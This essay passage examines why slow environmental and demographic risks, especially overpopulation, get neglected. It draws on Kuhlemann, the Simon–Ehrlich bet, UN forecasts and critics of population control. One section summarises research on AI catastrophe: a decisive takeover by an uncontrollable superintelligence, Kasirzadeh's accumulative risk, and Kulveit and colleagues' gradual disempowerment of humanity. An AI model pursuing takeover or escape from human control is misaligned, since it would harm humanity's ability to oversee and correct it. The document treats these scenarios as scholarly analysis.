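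Speed seems to matter in some comparisons. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, contrasts slow threats such as soil erosion and deforestation with damage to the ozone layer, which emerged fairly rapidly. Governments agreed a treaty to protect the ozone layer in 1987. That fits Kuhlemann's account, although it probably helped that the treaty dealt with a limited group of industrial chemicals, which could be cut without most people changing how they lived. The institute considers no single explanation sufficient for the neglect of slow threats.

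Measurement can also substitute for memory, because a temperature record stays the same when people get used to the heat. E.J. Milner-Gulland, one of Papworth's co-authors, recommends that young people talk to their elders and look at old photographs, but says that nothing can replace long-term, independent monitoring. The monitoring has to start early enough, however. In the soil example, with harvests varying as described, a researcher would typically need about 25 years of data to detect the decline at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers also have to choose a baseline, and Moore and colleagues note that scientists use anything from the preindustrial climate to the most recent 30 years.

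The remaining objection is that getting used to a change is sometimes the right response. A town that can no longer skate on its lake may build a rink, and people who buy air conditioning have good reason to complain less about the heat. Moore and colleagues found no sign of such adaptation in people's mood, but their main results for heat covered only humid places. As they point out, this may have excluded hot south-western states where air conditioning is common, and adaptation would be easiest to find there. Mood is also a narrow measure of adaptation, because a heatwave could make people as miserable as before while killing fewer of them. Calling acceptance a mistake requires showing that the harm continues, and whether it does is disputed in the case of overpopulation.

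### Gradual accounts of AI catastrophe

Speed also complicates the typology itself, because some researchers expect an AI catastrophe to develop slowly. In her 2024 paper on "accumulative" AI risk, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts it with a "decisive" takeover by a system such as an uncontrollable superintelligence. In the accumulative scenario, harms such as manipulation, security failures, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until society collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh also uses the image of the boiling frog.

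Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, an existential catastrophe, without a hostile AI or a final shock. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, that influence shrinks. Competition puts any one firm or country that holds back at a disadvantage. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to defend in the others. For instance, companies that no longer need many employees could use their wealth to press for laws that suit them.

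People might well get used to such changes. A generation that grew up with AI making most decisions about loans and jobs might not notice anything missing, much as younger residents of Cherry Burton were less aware that sparrows had declined. But whether a change is gradual depends on how quickly people's expectations adjust. Moore and colleagues found that this takes several years for the weather, so if AI transformed work faster than that, people would have little time to forget how things were before.

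Treating a sudden AI takeover and a gradual loss of control as separate risks would make Kuhlemann's claim easier to test, because both involve the same technology and many of the same researchers. If sudden risks attract more attention than slow ones, takeover should get more attention than gradual loss of control, even among people who already worry about AI. Kasirzadeh says that discussions of existential risk from AI often neglect the gradual risk, but a count of the research on each would be better evidence.

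## Conceit: faith in technology and in human exceptionalism

Kuhlemann's remaining explanation for neglect is that people trust human ingenuity too much. Her HuffPost UK article contrasts two stories. In the first, "humans are exceptional": ingenuity can fix any problem, almost no shortage is permanent, progress is never reversed, and people may one day settle other solar systems or leave their bodies behind. In the second, "humans are still animals", who depend on soil and water like any other species. Kuhlemann thinks the human population curve looks unnervingly like that of an ordinary mammal with no predators.

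The first story allows for disasters. Kuhlemann's examples include an asteroid, a solar storm, runaway AI, pandemics from laboratories and nuclear war. She finds even these flattering to humans because, as in her typology, human power is either the cause or the cure. A famine in an overcrowded world is not flattering in this way.

The observation is shrewd, but Kuhlemann doesn't test it. Hostile AI also fits it poorly, since a machine that outthinks everyone would end the human claim to superior intelligence. And people may pay attention to "charismatic" threats simply because they make good stories.

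In the late 1970s, the sociologists William Catton and Riley Dunlap criticized a similar assumption in their own discipline, that culture and technology freed humans from ecological limits. They came to call it "human exemptionalism". A species can be exceptional without being exempt from those limits, so Kuhlemann's two stories are not strict opposites. She tries to reconcile them at the end of her article, where she calls modern contraception a triumph of technology that sets people apart from other animals. Her remedy therefore relies partly on technology, though she thinks social norms also have to change. She objects to the belief that future inventions will make restraint unnecessary.

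### The pump and the well

To argue against relying on technology, Kuhlemann uses an equation associated with the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren: impact = population × affluence × technology. The equation is true by definition if affluence means output per person and technology means environmental damage per unit of output.

If the population grows by a quarter over 60 years, roughly as the United Nations now expects, and output per person grows by 2% a year, output per person would end up 3.3 times as high and total output 4.1 times as high. Damage per unit of output would then have to fall by 76% to keep total damage at its present level. Growth in output per person alone would require a fall of 70%, and population growth alone a fall of 20%. On these assumptions, rising affluence adds far more to the required reduction than population growth does.

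Technology can reduce the damage per unit of output, but Kuhlemann argues that it often speeds up extraction instead. She cites the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who wrote in the 1940s that recent technical advances had improved the pump and not the well. A stronger pump brings up more water each day, so the supply seems to be growing while the aquifer empties faster. Technology can also replace one problem with another, as when a dry country builds desalination plants that burn fossil fuels and kill marine life.

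She also cites Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use, so people use it for more things. If a new car needs half as much fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 20% further, fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%. Economists call this lost saving a rebound. The paradox arises only if the owner drives more than twice as far, so that fuel use rises. Kuhlemann sees mounting evidence that technology mostly improves the pump, but efficiency still saves some of the resource when the rebound is only partial.

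Kuhlemann considers population the least ambiguous of the three factors, because a smaller population does less damage at any given level of affluence and technology. That follows from the identity, but the three factors may not be independent. *Discussing why population growth is still ignored or denied* (Kopnina and Washington, 2016) shares Kuhlemann's concern about population but also cites the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that growing populations force people to farm more intensively and to invent ways of doing so. If Boserup is right, population growth itself changes the technology term, and the identity can't show by how much.

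### Optimism and technical fixes

Psychologists have studied optimism mainly as a belief about oneself. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 American college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. This bias could lead people to ignore a personal danger, but conceit in Kuhlemann's sense is about the prospects of the whole species.

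People seem much gloomier about the environment. Robert Gifford and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal pessimism and spatial optimism in environmental assessments*, surveyed 3,232 people in 18 countries. In every country but one, people expected environmental conditions to get worse. They tended to think that conditions were better close to home than elsewhere, but this bias disappeared when they were asked about the future. If the public believed that ingenuity would solve everything, it should have been more optimistic. Conceit may be more common among politicians, investors and economists, who have more influence on policy, but a survey of the general public can't test that.

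Researchers have also tested whether the prospect of a technical fix weakens support for cutting emissions, an effect they call moral hazard. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues gave 984 American adults information about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. People who read about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture the gas directly, saw climate change as less of a threat, which was linked to lower support for cutting emissions. Reading about replanting forests had no such indirect effect. In some cases, learning about removal also increased support in another way, which partly offset the drop.

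In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found no moral hazard. They had more than 650 participants and told some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants did more to offset carbon emissions than people who had not heard of the idea, apparently because it frightened them.

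These results are compatible if people relax when a fix sounds safe and worry when it sounds dangerous. That gives Kuhlemann's explanation some support, but only for certain technologies, and the effect in the first experiment was indirect. Neither experiment dealt with population.

### Failed forecasts and the 1980 bet

The strongest argument against calling faith in ingenuity conceit is its record on population. *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 bestseller by Paul Ehrlich and his uncredited wife Anne, predicted mass famines in the 1970s, as the London Review of Books' *Climate Politics and Procreation* recalls. There were famines in that decade, but they killed far fewer than the hundreds of millions of people the book forecast. The Green Revolution spread high-yielding crops, fertiliser and irrigation through much of Asia and Latin America, and the world's average cereal yield has roughly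 tripled since the early 1960s.

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, because shortages prompt people to find new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen after ten years, and they would pay him if it had fallen. The world added more than 800 million people during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket's real price fell by 58%, so Ehrlich's side paid Simon $576.07.

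Kuhlemann concedes that technology has improved people's lives and that billions more people now get enough to eat, while the number going hungry has stayed close to one billion. By her figures, that would be a quarter of the population in 1974 but only about 13% when she wrote. But she argues that present comfort is poor evidence about the future. Someone who has £1,000 to last a month and spends it all in a weekend is well off for two days but has nothing left for the rest of the month.

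Kuhlemann makes the same argument about the claim that farmers already grow enough food for 10 billion people. She objects that today's harvests depend on methods that cannot last, partly because of soil loss, and that people need livelihoods to buy food, while AI automation might make livelihoods scarcer. She adds that the population may not stop growing at 10 or 11 billion.

The £1,000 example shows that someone can have plenty while overspending, but it doesn't show that humanity has exceeded a sustainable population. The spender knows the limit is £1,000, whereas Kuhlemann says nobody can draw a precise line for a sustainable population or tell exactly when humanity crossed it. If good harvests can never count against the theory, its supporters need to identify other evidence that could. The failed forecasts should also reduce confidence in anyone who gives a date for disaster.

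The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Metal prices were high in 1980, and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. More importantly, metals have owners, who can profit by holding them back when they expect a shortage, so metal prices give some warning of scarcity. Nobody owns the atmosphere or the open sea, and the price of fish can stay low while fleets empty a fishery. Kuhlemann's argument therefore works best for goods that anyone can use up, rather than the traded goods that best suit Simon's.

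Measurements of how much of a resource remains are therefore better evidence than harvests or prices. Kuhlemann cites estimates that 30% of assessed fisheries are overfished and that about 1.4 billion people live where groundwater is pumped faster than it refills. These figures show overuse in particular places, but fishing quotas or charges for water might fix much of it without any change in population.

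Estimates of a sustainable world population vary widely because they depend on such choices. *Beyond ideological frames* (Samways, 2026), an editorial in a journal on population and sustainability, discusses a 2018 study by Daniel O'Neill and colleagues. The study found that the planet could meet the basic physical needs of seven billion people if resources were shared equally, but that a good life for all of them would take two to six times as many resources. Dividing seven billion by six and by two gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.5 billion people. O'Neill and colleagues thought a good life might be possible for all seven billion if societies radically improved how they provide for their members and put less emphasis on consumption.

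Kuhlemann defines overpopulation in terms of the consumption one can "realistically" expect, which would favour the lower range. But deciding what is realistic requires forecasting technology and politics, and she and the optimists disagree about that forecast.

### Population forecasts since 2018

When Kuhlemann wrote in 2018, the United Nations expected the world's population to reach 11 billion around 2086 and keep growing into the next century. She pointed out that earlier forecasts had proved too low. Since then, the UN has revised its forecasts downward. Voronoi, a data site, compares the last three editions, and Our World in Data's *Population and demography* (2026) was still using the 2024 edition in August 2026.

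| Forecast | Expected course of world population |
|---|---|
| UN figures used by Kuhlemann, 2018 | 11 billion around 2086, still growing after 2100 |
| UN, 2019 | 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing |
| UN, 2022 | Peak of 10.4 billion in 2086 |
| UN, 2024 | Peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084 |

The UN now expects the world's population to fall back to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it forecast a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade before. Lower birth rates in large countries are a main cause. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

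Some economists expect an even earlier peak. The Chinese news service Red Star News (红星新闻), in *新研究* (2026), reports on a paper in which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author forecast a peak of 9 billion in 2056. They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people by 2060, over a billion more than that peak, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026).

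A population peak undermines Kuhlemann's claim that growth has "no end in sight" and weakens her point that food for 11 billion people would not be enough because the population might go on to reach 16 billion. Fertility is also falling in many countries without the concerted effort she calls for. If women averaged 1.6 children where 2.1 were needed to replace each generation, every generation would be about 24% smaller than the last, and the population would eventually fall by more than half over three generations.

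Her central argument still holds because it concerns the size of the population rather than its growth. She considered seven billion people too many, so a peak of nine or ten billion would not reassure her, and species that go extinct before the peak will not return when the population shrinks. Samways cites a survey suggesting that many Americans already think the world's population is falling, so many people may confuse slower growth with decline.

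By Kuhlemann's own figures, lower birth rates could also achieve only a limited amount this century. In 2018, the UN's low variant, in which women have half a child fewer on average than in the central forecast, gave 7.3 billion people in 2100. The high variant, with half a child more, gave 16.5 billion. Birth rates matter a great deal over 80 years, but even the low variant leaves more people than she thinks the planet can sustain. Until well into the next century, most of the necessary reduction in damage would have to come from changes in consumption and technology, the two factors she trusts less.

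### Other reasons for the silence

Kuhlemann gives a more political explanation in her chapter *The elephant in the room*. She describes a taboo created partly by three interest groups, namely people who favour economic growth, religious conservatives and campaigners for social justice. In her account, it took hold at the UN's 1994 population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed to treat population growth as a symptom of poverty and inequality. Funding for family planning then fell sharply for many years. Conceit is part of this explanation, since she thinks believers in growth trust an invisible hand to keep population in balance, but the taboo also involves a fear of giving offence, which is different from overconfidence.

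Samways gives the example of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which names growth in population and in output per person as the strongest drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over the previous decade. The assessment's summary for policymakers does not mention population growth. The scientists involved had not overlooked the problem, and Samways blames the omission on a lack of institutional confidence.

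There were good reasons for caution. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to support compulsory sterilisation in India. In China and South Korea, birth control policies combined with a preference for sons led families to abort many female foetuses. Keele University's *'Overpopulation' and the environment* links the resulting shortage of women to trafficking from countries such as Vietnam.

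Betsy Hartmann, a longstanding critic of population control, objects to the idea of overpopulation itself. In Lacuna's *Overpopulation, Apocalypse, and Migration*, she argues that it puts the blame on poor people in the global South and in deprived parts of the West, while a rich minority does most of the damage. She adds that it gives the far right an environmental argument against immigration.

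Hartmann is right about who is causing the damage now. Samways cites Oxfam's estimate that the richest tenth of the world's people caused 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half 7%. Per person, the richest tenth emitted about 37 times as much as the poorest half. If the population grew by a quarter and the additional people emitted as little as the poorest half did, total emissions would rise by only 3.5%.

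People concerned about population reply that this assumes the newcomers will stay poor. If their emissions reached the average, the increase would be 25%. Kopnina and Washington make a similar point about growing middle classes and migration to richer countries. Samways adds that voluntary contraception and girls' education lower birth rates without coercion and are worth having anyway. This seems a fair answer to the charge that concern about population is inherently racist or coercive.

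This answer works less clearly for Kuhlemann. She recommends contraception and changing social norms, but she also thinks the right to have children must be limited or conditional, and that such collective problems generally can't be solved without restricting individual freedom. Critics who worry about coercion are therefore responding to part of her argument as well as to history.

The two sides also disagree about whether overpopulation is neglected. Kuhlemann describes a taboo, whereas Lacuna finds that belief in overpopulation is mainstream and taught in schools. Both could be right if the public talks freely about the subject while scientists and officials avoid it.

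Samways describes a shift in mainstream newspaper coverage from overpopulation to "underpopulation", driven by shrinking workforces and pension costs in rich countries. Kuhlemann dismisses fear of population decline as "primal and tribal", a relic of times when survival depended on having enough young men to fight. But an ageing society does face real expenses, and Chamie (2026), in *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic*, warns of serious economic and social consequences because governments are failing to adapt.

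Population decline is also slow, complex and driven by ordinary behaviour, so it should count as an unsexy risk by Kuhlemann's criteria. The press covers it anyway, perhaps because it threatens pensions and economic growth in the countries where many readers live.
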